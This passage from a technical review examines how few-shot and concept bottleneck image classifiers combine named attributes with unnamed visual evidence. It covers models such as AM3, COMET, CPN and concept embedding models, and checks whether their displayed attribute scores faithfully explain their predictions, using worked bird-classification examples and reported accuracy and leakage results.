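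The safeguards are weakest on CUB, the source of most of the other evidence. Saralajew and colleagues point out that PGCM treats each CUB photograph as a single part. Masking then excludes nothing, and each row pairs a picture of a whole bird with a list of attributes. A reviewer can confirm that the bird in the picture has a brown wing, but can't tell whether the network used the wing, the head or the background to match a new photograph to it. If the attributes come from species labels, finding any picture of the right species is enough to retrieve the correct list.

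## Component prototypes and learned fusion in few-shot classifiers

Learning prototypes of image parts requires many training images per class. A few-shot classifier has only a handful, often one to five, so its prototypes usually represent whole classes. Many designers add attributes to compensate for the missing images. The classifier then combines named attributes with unnamed visual evidence, and a trained step often sets their relative weights.

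### Averaging the example pictures

Most of these classifiers extend a design that Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), in which a class's prototype c is the average of its examples' features. A new picture with features f then belongs to class k with probability

p(k) = exp(−‖f − c_k‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f − c‖²),

where the sum runs over all candidate classes. Suppose a network computes only two features, and two photographs of blue grosbeaks have the features (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their prototype is (2, 1). If the indigo bunting's prototype is (0, 2) and a new picture has the features (1.5, 1), the squared distances are 0.25 and 3.25, and the grosbeak gets a probability of 95%.

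Training imitates this task in rounds called episodes. Each episode draws a few familiar classes, uses some of their pictures as examples and others as test pictures, and adjusts the network to reduce its errors.

Snell and colleagues point out that this rule is linear in the features, since

−‖f − c‖² = −‖f‖² + 2 f · c − ‖c‖²,

and the first term is the same for every class. The prototype is an average over the examples, so 2 f · c splits further into one term per example picture. A reviewer can see which example the new picture resembled most, but not in what respect.

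A prototype based on a single example can misrepresent its class. If the only photograph of a blue grosbeak shows a brown female, the prototype may lie far from most males. A written description avoids this problem, and Snell and colleagues also built a zero-shot version in which a second network turns a description of the class into its prototype. Later designs combined photographs and descriptions.

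### Earlier ways of adding attributes and parts

Xing, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Few-Shot Learning*, proposed a mixing step called AM3. For each class it computes

p = λ × p_vis + (1 − λ) × w,

where p_vis is the average of the example pictures. The vector w comes from a small network that receives a numerical representation of the class name or, on CUB, the whole row of 312 attributes. A second small network reads w and outputs λ, a number between 0 and 1.

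On CUB, AM3 raised the accuracy of a prototypical network from 68.8% to 73.6% with one example per class, and from 76.4% to 79.9% with five. Using the attributes alone gave 51.3%. λ shows how much weight the description received. But the 312 attribute values pass through a hidden layer to produce w, so the score has no separate term for an attribute such as "hooked beak".

Xing and colleagues found that, across models, the average λ rose with the number of examples, so AM3 relied more on pictures when it had more of them. Within one trained model, however, λ depends only on the class's text or attributes, so it stays the same whether the example photograph is sharp or blurred.

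Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2020), in *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning*, used body parts instead. Their method, COMET, cuts a box around each of the 15 marked parts of a CUB bird and computes features and a prototype for each part separately. It then adds up the distances:

total distance to class k = Σⱼ d(fⱼ, c_kⱼ),

where j runs over the parts. The smallest total wins, and no learned weights intervene. The beak's distance can't depend on pixels outside the beak's box, which gives COMET better grounding than most of the models trained on attribute labels. The named units are parts, though, so COMET can report that two beaks are similar without reporting that both are hooked.

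COMET also includes one "part" that covers the whole picture. In an invented example, a bird's distances to the grosbeak are 1.0 for the beak, 0.5 for the belly and 4.0 for the whole picture, and its distances to the bunting are 3.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The totals are 5.5 for the grosbeak and 4.5 for the bunting, so COMET picks the bunting, even though the beak, the only named part that distinguishes the two species, is closer to the grosbeak's. Cao and colleagues observed that sorting pictures by the whole-picture distance often grouped them by background.

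The method ranks parts by inverted distance, so the closest part counts as the most important. For the bunting in this example, that is the belly, which matches both species equally well and so can't have affected the choice. The difference between the two species' distances for each part is a better measure of its importance. Cao and colleagues checked their importance scores against independent evidence only for cell types, where the 20 highest-ranked gene groups included 71% of the relevant ones on average. For birds, they gave only examples of important parts, such as the parakeet auklet's nearly circular beak.

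With one example per class, COMET reached 67.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 57.1% for a prototypical network. An ensemble of ordinary prototypical networks reached 64.0%, so combining several predictions may account for much of the improvement, regardless of which concepts they are named after.

*Prototype Completion with Primitive Knowledge for Few-Shot Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes a third approach, representing an attribute by the average features of all training pictures whose class has it. The average for "long face" might then be taken over horses and kangaroos, and include everything else they share. A trained network uses these averages to fill in what a class's few example pictures lack. A last step fuses the completed prototype with the plain average of the examples, using a separate mixing weight for each feature.

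They also deliberately corrupted the attribute knowledge, which is rare in this literature. They added or removed each class's attributes at random with a given probability, then tested on everyday objects from ImageNet with five candidate classes and one example of each.

| Probability of a wrong entry | Completed prototype only | After fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.62% | 73.13% |
| 0.1 | 59.28% | 71.80% |
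| 0.2 | 55.39% | 70.77% |
| 0.3 | 51.97% | 69.97% |

At the highest level of corruption, the completed prototype did worse than the plain average of the examples, which scored 61.22%. After fusion, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only about three points. Zhang and colleagues present this as robustness. The accuracy is robust, but this also means a reviewer can learn little from it about whether the attributes are right. The fusion step also uses the unlabelled test images to estimate the prototypes, which probably explains part of its resilience.

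### One vector for each attribute

Lyu and Wang (2023), in *Compositional Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Classification*, objected that methods like AM3 treat the attribute row as a single block. Their two-stage model, CPN, learns a separate vector for each attribute, called a *component prototype*, and builds classes by adding these vectors.

The first stage uses only the training classes. If z_cj is the value of attribute j in the signature of class c, and r̂ⱼ is the attribute's vector scaled to length 1, the class prototype is

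p_c = Σⱼ z_cj × r̂ⱼ.

The model scores a picture for each class by the cosine of the angle between the picture's features and p_c, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training adjusts the feature network and the attribute vectors together so that the right class gets the highest cosine, but this stage does not compare pictures with individual attributes.

The second stage practises few-shot tasks. For each candidate class, the model builds two prototypes: the attribute sum p_comp, from the formula above, and the visual prototype p_vis, which is the average of the example pictures. It scales both to length 1, marked with a hat, and mixes them:

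p_fuse = λ × p̂_comp + (1 − λ) × p̂_vis.

Here λ is the weight of the attributes, the reverse of AM3's convention. A single trained layer G computes it from the attribute sum alone, as λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−G(p̂_comp))). Each class therefore has its own λ, which is the same for every photograph. This stage trains G and continues to adjust the attribute vectors.

To recognise a new species, CPN needs the species' attribute signature as well as one or more photographs, so it receives more information than an ordinary few-shot classifier.

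### Splitting a fused score

A reviewer can take the final score apart exactly. Let f̂ be a picture's features scaled to length 1. The score for a class is the cosine between f̂ and p_fuse, which equals

Σⱼ λ × zⱼ × (f̂ · r̂ⱼ) / (‖p_comp‖ × ‖p_fuse‖) + (1 − λ) × (f̂ · p̂_vis) / ‖p_fuse‖.

The sum has one term per attribute. The part after it is a visual remainder with no names, though it splits into one term per example picture, as in a prototypical network. The length of the fused vector divides everything. If ρ is the cosine between the class's two prototypes, that length is

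‖p_fuse‖ = √(λ² + (1 − λ)² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρ).

In an invented case, a photograph has these similarities to two classes, and ρ is 0.5 for both:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to attribute sum | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Similarity to visual prototype | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| λ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Length of fused vector | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| Attribute part of the score | 0.473 | 0.289 |
| Visual part of the score | 0.068 | 0.346 |
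| Final score | 0.540 | 0.635 |

The model chooses class B over class A although B scores 0.184 lower on the attribute part, because B scores 0.279 higher on the visual part, where the evidence is unnamed. A display of B's strongest attributes would list real terms from the calculation but give the wrong reason for the choice.

The attribute part splits further into a contribution from each attribute. Suppose class A has only two attributes, "hooked beak" and "striped wing", each with the value 1, and the photograph's similarities to their vectors are 0.70 and 0.26. If the sum of the two vectors has length 1.6, the beak contributes 0.345 and the wing 0.128, which add up to 0.473.

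λ is a poor summary of these contributions. For class A it is 0.7, yet attributes supply about 87% of the score. For class B it is 0.5, and they supply 45%. The length matters too. If A's two prototypes were at right angles instead of having a cosine of 0.5, its fused vector would be shorter and its score would rise from 0.540 to 0.630, almost level with B, although the photograph would be no more similar to either prototype.

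The split is arithmetically exact, but it shows only whether the class followed from the displayed terms, not whether f̂ · r̂ⱼ measures attribute j. The visual remainder may also contain valid but unlabeled evidence about beaks and wings.

### Whether a component prototype means its name

Lyu and Wang write that the ablation experiments below verify that CPN learns "meaningful component prototypes". Their formula for the class prototype gives a reason to doubt this on CUB, but this is an inference from the formula that they neither make nor test.

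Training compares pictures only with the sums, so any set of attribute vectors that produces the same sums fits the training data equally well. CUB has 312 attributes, and CPN trains on 100 species. The 100 sums fix at most 100 independent combinations of the 312 vectors and leave at least 212 undetermined. Requiring every vector to have length 1 removes only one free number per attribute. If each vector has 512 numbers, more than 108,000 numbers remain free, based on a count of unknowns and equations.

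If the training species with hooked beaks are exactly those with striped wings, each sum contains both attributes' vectors or neither. Swapping the two vectors then does not change any class prototype or any prediction on the training species, but it does swap the contributions displayed for the beak and the wing.

Training doesn't favour the right assignment in such a case. It corrects each attribute's vector based on the errors of the classes that have the attribute, so attributes that occur together across the training species, as "brown wing" and "brown back" often might, get similar corrections. Their vectors may differ by little more than their random starting values.

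Attribute Label Embedding has the same ambiguity, and its extent depends on the dataset. On SUN, CPN trains on 580 scene classes with only 102 attributes, so the class prototypes generally determine the attribute vectors. But even a fully determined vector can represent something other than the attribute it is named after. If scenes suitable for eating nearly always contain tables, the "eating" vector may respond to tables.

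The second stage gives another reason to doubt that the attribute vectors represent their attributes. It adjusts the vectors again to reduce errors in the fused score, and a vector can do this by correcting a typical mistake of the visual prototypes, even if the correction has nothing to do with its attribute.

However, after the first stage, classifying new species by their attribute sums alone was 82% accurate among five candidates, compared with 20% for guessing and 19% with random attribute vectors. This is serious evidence that training did not assign the vectors arbitrarily. If it had, the sums for species with new combinations of attributes should often point the wrong way, as in the example of a species with a hooked beak and a plain wing.

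But this evidence tests only the sums of the vectors, and some sums can be correct even when the individual vectors are not. If a new species' signature is exactly halfway between those of two training species, its prototype is exactly halfway between their prototypes, whatever the individual vectors are. The same holds for any weighted combination of training signatures. Many bird species resemble mixtures of others, so good transfer to new species could come largely from interpolation between familiar ones. A reviewer could measure this by replacing each new signature with the closest combination of training signatures. If accuracy stays at 82%, it doesn't depend on the part of the vectors that training left undetermined.

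Training the model twice from different random starts also directly tests whether the vectors represent what they are named after. If they do, both models should rank photographs by "hooked beak" in roughly the same order. If the rankings differ but the accuracies are similar, at least one of the two displays is wrong.

### Reading the ablation

Lyu and Wang compared several versions of the class prototype, each averaged over 5,000 test tasks with five candidate classes.

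| Class prototype | CUB, 1 example | CUB, 5 examples | SUN, 1 example | SUN, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual alone | 79.62% | 92.11% | 71.21% | 86.61% |
| Attributes alone | 82.04% | 82.10% | 85.63% | 85.53% |
| Visual and random attribute vectors | 79.66% | 92.13% | 71.21% | 86.60% |
| Visual and attributes, no second adjustment | 84.54% | 89.34% | 86.54% | 88.28% |
| Full CPN | 87.29% | 92.54% | 88.07% | 89.21% |

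The attribute rows hardly change with the number of examples because the attribute sum doesn't use the examples. With one example, adding attributes to the visual prototype raises accuracy by 7.7 points on birds and 16.9 points on scenes, so the attribute vectors clearly influence many of these decisions. With five examples, the gain on birds falls to 0.4 points.

A model with random attribute vectors (third row) is as accurate as the visual prototype alone, and on birds with five examples it comes within half a point of the full CPN. It would still produce a complete display, with a λ for each class and a contribution for each of the 312 attributes. An accuracy of 92% on this task therefore doesn't show that the attribute terms mean anything.

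Lyu and Wang's tables don't include λ, so they don't show whether G learned to give the random vectors a λ near 0. Accuracy could have held up without this, because a random vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything and so adds close to nothing to any class's score. If λ were 0.5 for every class, the visual prototypes would still determine nearly all the predictions, even though the value would suggest that the prototypes and the random vectors contributed equally.

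Without the second adjustment, fusion with five examples reached 89.34%, almost three points less than the visual prototype alone. A λ close to 0 in the mixing layer would have avoided this loss. The layer probably didn't learn such a value because it was trained on tasks from the 100 familiar species, for which the attribute sums had already been fitted and looked more reliable than they are for new species. With the second adjustment, fusion was more accurate than the visual prototype alone. The adjustment's effect on the attributes is unknown because the table doesn't give the accuracy of the adjusted attribute sums on their own.

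Even a large accuracy gain from attributes wouldn't show how the full model classifies a given photograph. If the visual prototype alone classifies 92.11% of images correctly and the full model 92.54%, and both were tested on the same images, the attributes changed at least 0.4% of the predictions. They could have changed up to 15.4% if most changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. With one example, the range is 7.7% to 33.1%.

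Attribute labels may also have affected the results in the "visual alone" row, because the network learned its visual features in the first stage, while being fitted to attribute sums. The labels can thus improve a classifier that no longer uses attributes in its decisions, as they did in Koh and colleagues' network with attributes as an extra task.

Changing the input to the mixing layer G had little effect on accuracy. When G received the visual prototype instead of the attribute sum, accuracy on birds was 86.36% with one example and 92.56% with five. When it received both, accuracy was 87.01% and 92.77%. The models may still differ considerably in how much they rely on attributes and on images, which their accuracies would hardly reveal.

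Lyu and Wang also present two-dimensional maps of the features, in which each class's attribute sum lies among that class's images. Like the accuracy results, these maps support the sums, but Lyu and Wang report no test of whether a single attribute vector responds to its attribute.

### Checks on a finished model

Most of the missing evidence is cheap to produce, because it requires only new arithmetic on features that the model has already computed.

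1. Publish λ for every class, together with both similarities and the length of the fused vector for each photograph. Anyone can then redo the split.
2. Set λ to 1 and to 0 for all classes and count how often the predicted class changes. In the invented case, λ = 1 gives class A and λ = 0 gives class B. With a common λ for both classes, the answer switches at 0.8.
3. Swap the vectors of two attributes and count the changes again. The swap changes a class's sum by (zᵢ − zⱼ) × (r̂ⱼ − r̂ᵢ), which is zero if the class has the same value for both, so the pair has to be one on which the candidate classes differ.
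4. Take pictures of a single species and test whether f̂ · r̂ⱼ is higher for those in which workers saw the attribute. Keeping to one species rules out a score that merely recognises it.

A decision that changes when λ is set to 1 depended on the pictures, but may still have been correct. If swapping the two vectors changes many decisions, the model uses them, but their names may still be wrong. If neither the swap nor setting λ to 0 changes much, the attribute display has little to do with the model's choices. Only the last check on the list directly tests meaning, and it should include blurring the named part, since a wing score can still come from the head.

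### Newer mixtures of text and pictures

Recent few-shot methods mostly start from CLIP or a similar network, where a text vector replaces the attribute sum. In the simplest form, *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) mixes the average of the example pictures with the average of several texts such as "a photo of a hen", using one fixed weight for all classes. A reviewer can easily repeat that calculation, but the texts describe each class only by its name.

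Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026), in *Project and Mix*, restrict the image prototypes to the main directions along which the class texts differ before mixing. They combine the result with a second classifier that uses only image features, which adds another unnamed contribution. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) uses text that is closer to attributes. For satellite images, it uses handwritten phrases such as "dense tree canopy" for forest. For textures and pet breeds, however, it fills templates with the class name, as in "{class name} texture", so the supposed concept just repeats the class name.

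The most thorough study of the mixing weight is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*. They tested 4,800 combinations of image collection, network, prompt, number of examples and random draw. Their λ is the weight of the pictures. The usual justification for mixing is statistical: a few pictures give an unbiased but noisy estimate of the class average, and the text gives a stable but biased one. If g² is the squared distance from the text vector to the true average and v is the noise in the picture prototype, the smallest expected squared error comes from

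λ = g² / (g² + v).

In practice this formula gave values of λ around 0.96, which nearly discards the text, and its accuracy was 8.5 points below that of the best λ. On food photographs with four examples per class, the best λ was about 0.09. Part of the discrepancy comes from an offset between CLIP's text and image vectors that is the same for every class and makes up 78% of the squared distance between them. The formula treats this offset as an error in the text, but it adds roughly the same amount to every class's score and so has little effect on which class scores highest. Li and colleagues attribute 26% of the lost accuracy to this mistake.

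They also found that λ can be set well from the few examples alone, by leaving out one example at a time. Even so, two linear classifiers beat the best possible mixture by 1.5 and 1.9 points on average, so a designer needs a reason other than accuracy to keep the mixture.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) is one of two recent studies that measure more than accuracy. It also measures whether its method recovers the correct concepts, and reports better results than other interpretable methods on both measures in few-shot tests. Its concepts are steps in a hierarchy of categories, such as from "animal" to "bird". If the class determines the correct path, a model that recognises the class can infer the rest of the path from it, much as with CUB's species labels.

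In *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, Liu, Deng and Shao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image network on satellite images, diseased plants, skin lesions and chest X-rays. They used one or five examples per class, with either class names or detailed descriptions as the text. As a control, they ran a version of the swap, giving every class in a task another class's description. They conclude that the benefit of descriptions depends on the correct pairing, though chest X-rays with one example per class were a weak case.

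They also found that the benefit depends on when it is measured. On satellite and plant images, descriptions improved accuracy by 8 to 22 points before fine-tuning but by only 0.7 to 3 points afterwards. On skin lesions and X-rays, they helped only after fine-tuning. Testing the descriptions on the original CLIP therefore gives little information about their role in the adapted classifier.

Liu and colleagues' control assigns the wrong descriptions before fine-tuning, so it measures whether correct text is a better starting point for learning. Exchanging the descriptions after fine-tuning would test what the finished classifier uses. Their control also exchanges whole descriptions, whereas testing whether a classifier relies on "hooked beak" would require changing only that phrase.

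## Embeddings, residuals and other side channels

Like few-shot classifiers, many concept bottleneck models combine attributes with unnamed evidence. They do this through a side channel, because the attribute list rarely contains everything the task needs. In the earlier example, two species differ only in leg colour, which the list leaves out. If the species are equally common, telling them apart takes one bit of information, which the photograph contains but none of the named scores is meant to record.

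*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that attribute lists are usually incomplete. Labelling images is expensive, and designers can't foresee every attribute a later task will need. A list without "scales", for example, makes reptiles hard to recognise. Lists from language models cover only properties that have a name, and models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Tapli and colleagues note that extra unnamed units can narrow this gap, but part of the prediction then no longer depends on attributes a person can read.

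The general form of the label predictor is f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ stands for the attribute scores and ψ(x) for any other numbers the model computes from the image x. How f combines the two determines how well a reviewer can separate their effects on the predicted label.

### A residual on top of the attribute total

The hybrid version of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc model adds a second predictor that works directly on the image features z. With a linear label predictor, the total for class c is

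T_c = b_c + Σⱼ w_cj × sⱼ + r_c · z.

The first two terms are the ordinary attribute total, and r_c is a row of unnamed learned weights. The designers train the attribute part first, then keep it fixed, so the last term, the *residual*, learns to correct the mistakes the attributes leave.

In an invented example, a photograph gets these totals:

| | Grosbeak | Bunting | Grosbeak's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
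| Attribute total | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Residual | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Final total | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The model predicts the grosbeak because the residual favours it by 1.5, while the attributes favour the bunting by only 0.4. The residual therefore accounts for 79% of the two leads' combined size (1.5 of 1.9). A developer can print this share under every photograph, and can split the fused score of a few-shot model in the same way. The developer can also count how often removing the residual changes the predicted class across a test set.

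Correcting an attribute score changes only the attribute part of the prediction. Suppose a birdwatcher removes a false wing-bar score, which shifts the result by 1.0 towards the bunting. The attributes now favour the bunting by 1.4, but the residual still favours the grosbeak by 1.5, so the model still predicts grosbeak. Some of that 1.5 may come from the same shadows that caused the false wing-bar score.

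### Unnamed units beside the named scores

A hybrid concept bottleneck model, a design that Espinosa Zarlenga traces to Mahinpei and colleagues, widens the bottleneck itself. Next to the attribute scores it has extra units u₁, u₂ and so on, which no attribute label constrains. With a linear label predictor, the total is

T_c = b_c + Σⱼ w_cj × sⱼ + Σₘ v_cm × uₘ.

A reviewer can split this sum too, but the result means less, because training usually adjusts the named and unnamed units together. Suppose one extra unit learns to copy the wing-bar score exactly. A weight of 4 on the score and 0 on the copy then gives the same total as a weight of 1 on the score and 3 on the copy, so every photograph gets the same class. But in the second case, the displayed contribution of the wing bars is a quarter as large, and so is the effect of correcting the score. The displayed share therefore depends partly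 on how training happened to divide the weight. The post-hoc design prevents this by fitting the attributes first, so that they account for as much as they can before the residual is added.

A neural network label predictor has no such sum to split, but the reviewer still knows which inputs have names and can replace the unnamed ones with their average values to see whether the predicted class changes.

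### Two vectors for each attribute

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, don't keep the extra information in separate units. For each attribute i, the network computes two vectors from the image, eᵢ⁺ for "present" and eᵢ⁻ for "absent". It calculates the displayed score pᵢ from these two vectors and then uses the score to mix them:

ĉᵢ = pᵢ × eᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) × eᵢ⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixtures for all attributes, not the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga uses 16 numbers per vector, so with 112 attributes the predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the reader sees 112 scores.

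Both vectors depend on the photograph, so the same score can produce different mixtures. Suppose two photographs each score 0.9 for "cone-shaped beak". The "absent" vector is (0, 0) in both, but the "present" vector is (2, 1) in the first and (2, −1) in the second, so the mixtures are (1.8, 0.9) and (1.8, −0.9). If the label predictor calculates the grosbeak's lead over the bunting as the first number plus twice the second, the beak adds 3.6 points to the lead in the first photograph and nothing in the second, although the reader sees the same score for both.

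With a linear label predictor, the contribution of attribute i to the lead is

v · eᵢ⁻ + pᵢ × v · (eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻),

where v holds the weights that favour one class over the other. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a fixed weight multiplies the score. Here the multiplier, v · (eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻), comes from the image and was 4 in one photograph and 0 in the other. A reviewer can compute each attribute's total contribution, but can't divide it into a share for the score and a share for the unnamed evidence, because the two multiply each other. A label predictor with hidden layers would remove even the separate contributions.

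The reviewer can still change one score from 0 to 1 while holding the two vectors fixed, and see whether the class changes. This works partly because training randomly replaces scores with the attributes' true values, with a probability of 25% in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, so the label predictor learns to respond to corrected scores. The extra information remains after a correction. Raising the beak score to 1 gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), so the label predictor can still tell the two photographs apart.

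### What the displayed scores can support

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much concept embedding models use information beyond their displayed scores on CUB. They subtracted the accuracy of their linear probe on the attribute scores from the model's accuracy, and call the difference the *bypass gap*. They also probed the embedding vectors. The table includes the jointly trained concept bottleneck models from their earlier probe results for comparison.

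| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| Embedding model, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 points |
| Joint model, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | | 3.6 points |
| Joint model, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | | 1.0 point |

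The embedding model's accuracy clearly exceeds what its scores support, and the gap is larger if a reader rounds each score to a yes or a no. With per-image labels, the model reaches 67.5% accuracy, while the rounded scores support only 38.8%, about as much as the workers' answers do.

The joint model's 3.6-point gap needs a different explanation, because in the standard design the label predictor receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues caution that this model's label predictor was trained together with its image network, whereas they fitted the probe afterwards to frozen scores. Part of the gap may come from that difference rather than from a separate route. They also had no probe of the joint model's internal features to test this, so they advise against comparing its gap directly with the embedding model's. The gap of 1.0 point with per-image labels is smaller than the variation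 between training runs.

A fairer comparison for the embedding model is between a probe on the embeddings and a probe on the scores, since the team fitted both in the same way after training. The embedding probe is more accurate by 5.3 points with species labels and by 16.3 with per-image labels. It also comes within two points of the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear probes are adequate here, although a more flexible probe might find combinations of scores that a linear one misses.

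A model can have a small bypass gap without using its scores. With species labels, the scores nearly identify the species by themselves, so a probe can match most of the model's answers even if the label predictor relies on other numbers. This could explain why the gap is only about half as large with species labels. The earlier blurring test showed that the embedding model's answer can change while its scores stay almost the same.

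Comparing accuracies can also hide disagreements. A model that is right on 76.9% of photographs and a probe that is right on 69.7% must differ on at least 7.2% of them, but they could differ on many more. A reviewer learns more from the share of photographs on which both predict the same species.

### A leakage score near zero

A leakage measure uses the attribute scores, so it can miss a side channel entirely. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) show this in *Measuring What Matters* with artificial pictures for which they know the exact rule behind each class. The models sort cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by body parts such as the head and antennae. Pointy feet are the strongest sign of a Glorp. One attribute list doesn't include "pointy feet" and names only the six foot shapes in the training pictures. The test pictures contain ten foot shapes, so 40% of the test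 robots have feet that match nothing on the list.

The team compared four designs on this incomplete list: an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic model that represents each attribute by a vector with some uncertainty, and an energy-based model. The energy-based model uses the same encoding of the image to detect the attributes and to predict the class. It predicts the class directly from the image until someone corrects an attribute, then uses the attribute values instead.

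The table gives Parisini and colleagues' two leakage measures for each design.

| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Leakage about the class | Leakage between attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 77.6% | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 85.8% | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model | 86.1% | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 74.0% | 0.002 | 0.000 |

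By these measures, the energy-based model has the least leakage of the four, with values near zero. Its predictions don't pass through the displayed attributes, so the attribute scores have no reason to carry extra class information. This follows from the model's design and doesn't depend on the training run. Inaccurate scores can also produce near-zero values, because the formulas assign 0 to a score that carries less information than the true attribute. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so the small differences among the other three models may not be reliable.

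Skirzyński and colleagues exposed the problem by rounding each model's predicted attributes to yes or no and feeding them back as if a person had supplied them as corrections. This changed none of the displayed yes-or-no answers, so accuracy would stay the same if those answers determined the class. It stayed the same for the ordinary model. With a list of the attributes that matter, accuracy fell by 16.4 points for the embedding model, 15.3 for the probabilistic model and 11.2 for the energy-based model. With attribute labels from CLIP, the energy-based model lost 44.5 points. These figures cover only robots whose predicted type was likely to change after a correction, so the effect over all robots would be smaller.

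The robot results also show that a side channel may hold information that the model doesn't use. In four runs of the embedding model, a probe fitted to the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat feet at least 99% of the time. A probe fitted to the training robots was right only 30% to 90% of the time on the same task. The label predictor had also learned from the training robots, and in three of the runs, pointy feet moved its output by 7.6 to 13.3 points for familiar foot shapes but by less than 2 for unfamiliar ones. A successful probe therefore shows that the embedding contains the information, but a separate test is needed to show that the information affects the predicted class.

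### Measuring and limiting reliance

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) treat existing side-channel designs as special cases of one probabilistic model. They argue that designers have lacked a principled way to control how much interpretability they give up for accuracy. Their SIS regularization penalizes the model during training for relying on the side channel, so a designer can trade some accuracy for a model that depends more on its attributes.

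They analyze reliance together with the label predictor's expressivity, which is how complicated a rule it can represent. Both matter to a reviewer. A deep label predictor without a side channel uses only the displayed scores, but nobody can read its rule. When a linear label predictor is combined with a strong residual, the rule is easy to read but omits much of the evidence.

A reviewer can measure how much a finished model relies on its side channel by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. If 620 of 1,000 photographs keep their predicted class after the reviewer replaces the unnamed values with their averages, the other 380 predictions depended on those values. For a concept embedding model, the reviewer can replace each attribute's two vectors with their averages over the training images and keep the attribute's score. With a linear label predictor, each score then has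 a fixed weight, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The averages are a crude substitute because the label predictor may not have been trained on such inputs, and some predictions may change for that reason alone.

Penalising the side channel can also reduce reliance on it while increasing leakage, the opposite of the pattern in the energy-based model. A model that loses its extra units may instead encode the difference in leg colour in another attribute's score. A designer who reports only reliance or only leakage can therefore improve that figure by making the other worse.

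### The case for extra information

Espinosa Zarlenga, first author of the paper that introduced concept embedding models, objects to treating all leakage as a defect. He counts side channels as leakage. He argues that if the attribute list is incomplete, an accurate model must get the missing information from somewhere, and that the aim should be to control where it goes.

He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Write c for the true attributes, R for the extra information in the model, and c̄ᵢ for the part that changes when someone corrects attribute i. *Sufficiency* requires that

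I(y, R | c) ≈ I(y, x | c),

so that R supplies whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the attributes. In the example with the two species, R must contain the one bit about leg colour. *Localisation* requires that

I(y, c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y, cᵢ | c₋ᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the extra information stored with attribute i, and the subscript −i means all the other attributes. In words, the correctable part of an attribute should add as much about the class as the true attribute would. The exact copy of the wing-bar score violates this condition. Once the model has the copy, the score itself adds nothing.

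To encourage both properties, he adds a term to training. It replaces all the predicted attributes with their true values, leaves the extra information in place, and penalises errors in the class:

L_int = L_Y(f(c, ψ(x)), y).

This form applies to a hybrid model. The true values are perfectly reliable, so the label predictor benefits from using them, and the unnamed units can specialise in information the attributes lack. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this loss leads to sufficiency, but the proof assumes localisation. He hypothesises that training also produces localisation, since neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first.

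He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 attributes, from 7 of the 28 groups. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed units and the extra loss reached 73.3% species accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. The two models' attribute scores were about equally accurate. Correcting attributes improved the hybrid's accuracy only when it was trained with the extra loss. After several corrections, that hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was with every attribute corrected. Experiments on four other tasks gave similar results, though on SUN he also had to switch off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training to keep the models from memorising images.

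These experiments show that a side channel doesn't always prevent useful corrections, but they don't show that the hybrid predicted the class from the displayed scores alone. On at least 25.7% of the test photographs, the hybrid was right and the independent model was wrong, and the 500 unnamed units are the obvious source of the difference. A probe trained on the hybrid's own 22 scores would directly measure how well those scores alone predict the class.

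Another of his experiments shows that a successful correction proves little about the original decision. He applied only the extra loss to 22 internal units of an ordinary network, without training it to detect attributes. The network learned to respond correctly when he set those units to the true attribute values. The units also came to track the attributes to some extent, ranking a photograph with the attribute above one without it about 81% of the time. But the network had no bottleneck, so other units could still carry any information to the class prediction.

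For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest label-predictor weights in the hybrid and the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as the 4.5 for two independent models with different random starts. When the hybrid was trained without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched. He takes this as a strong indication that the hybrid uses attributes much as the independent model does.

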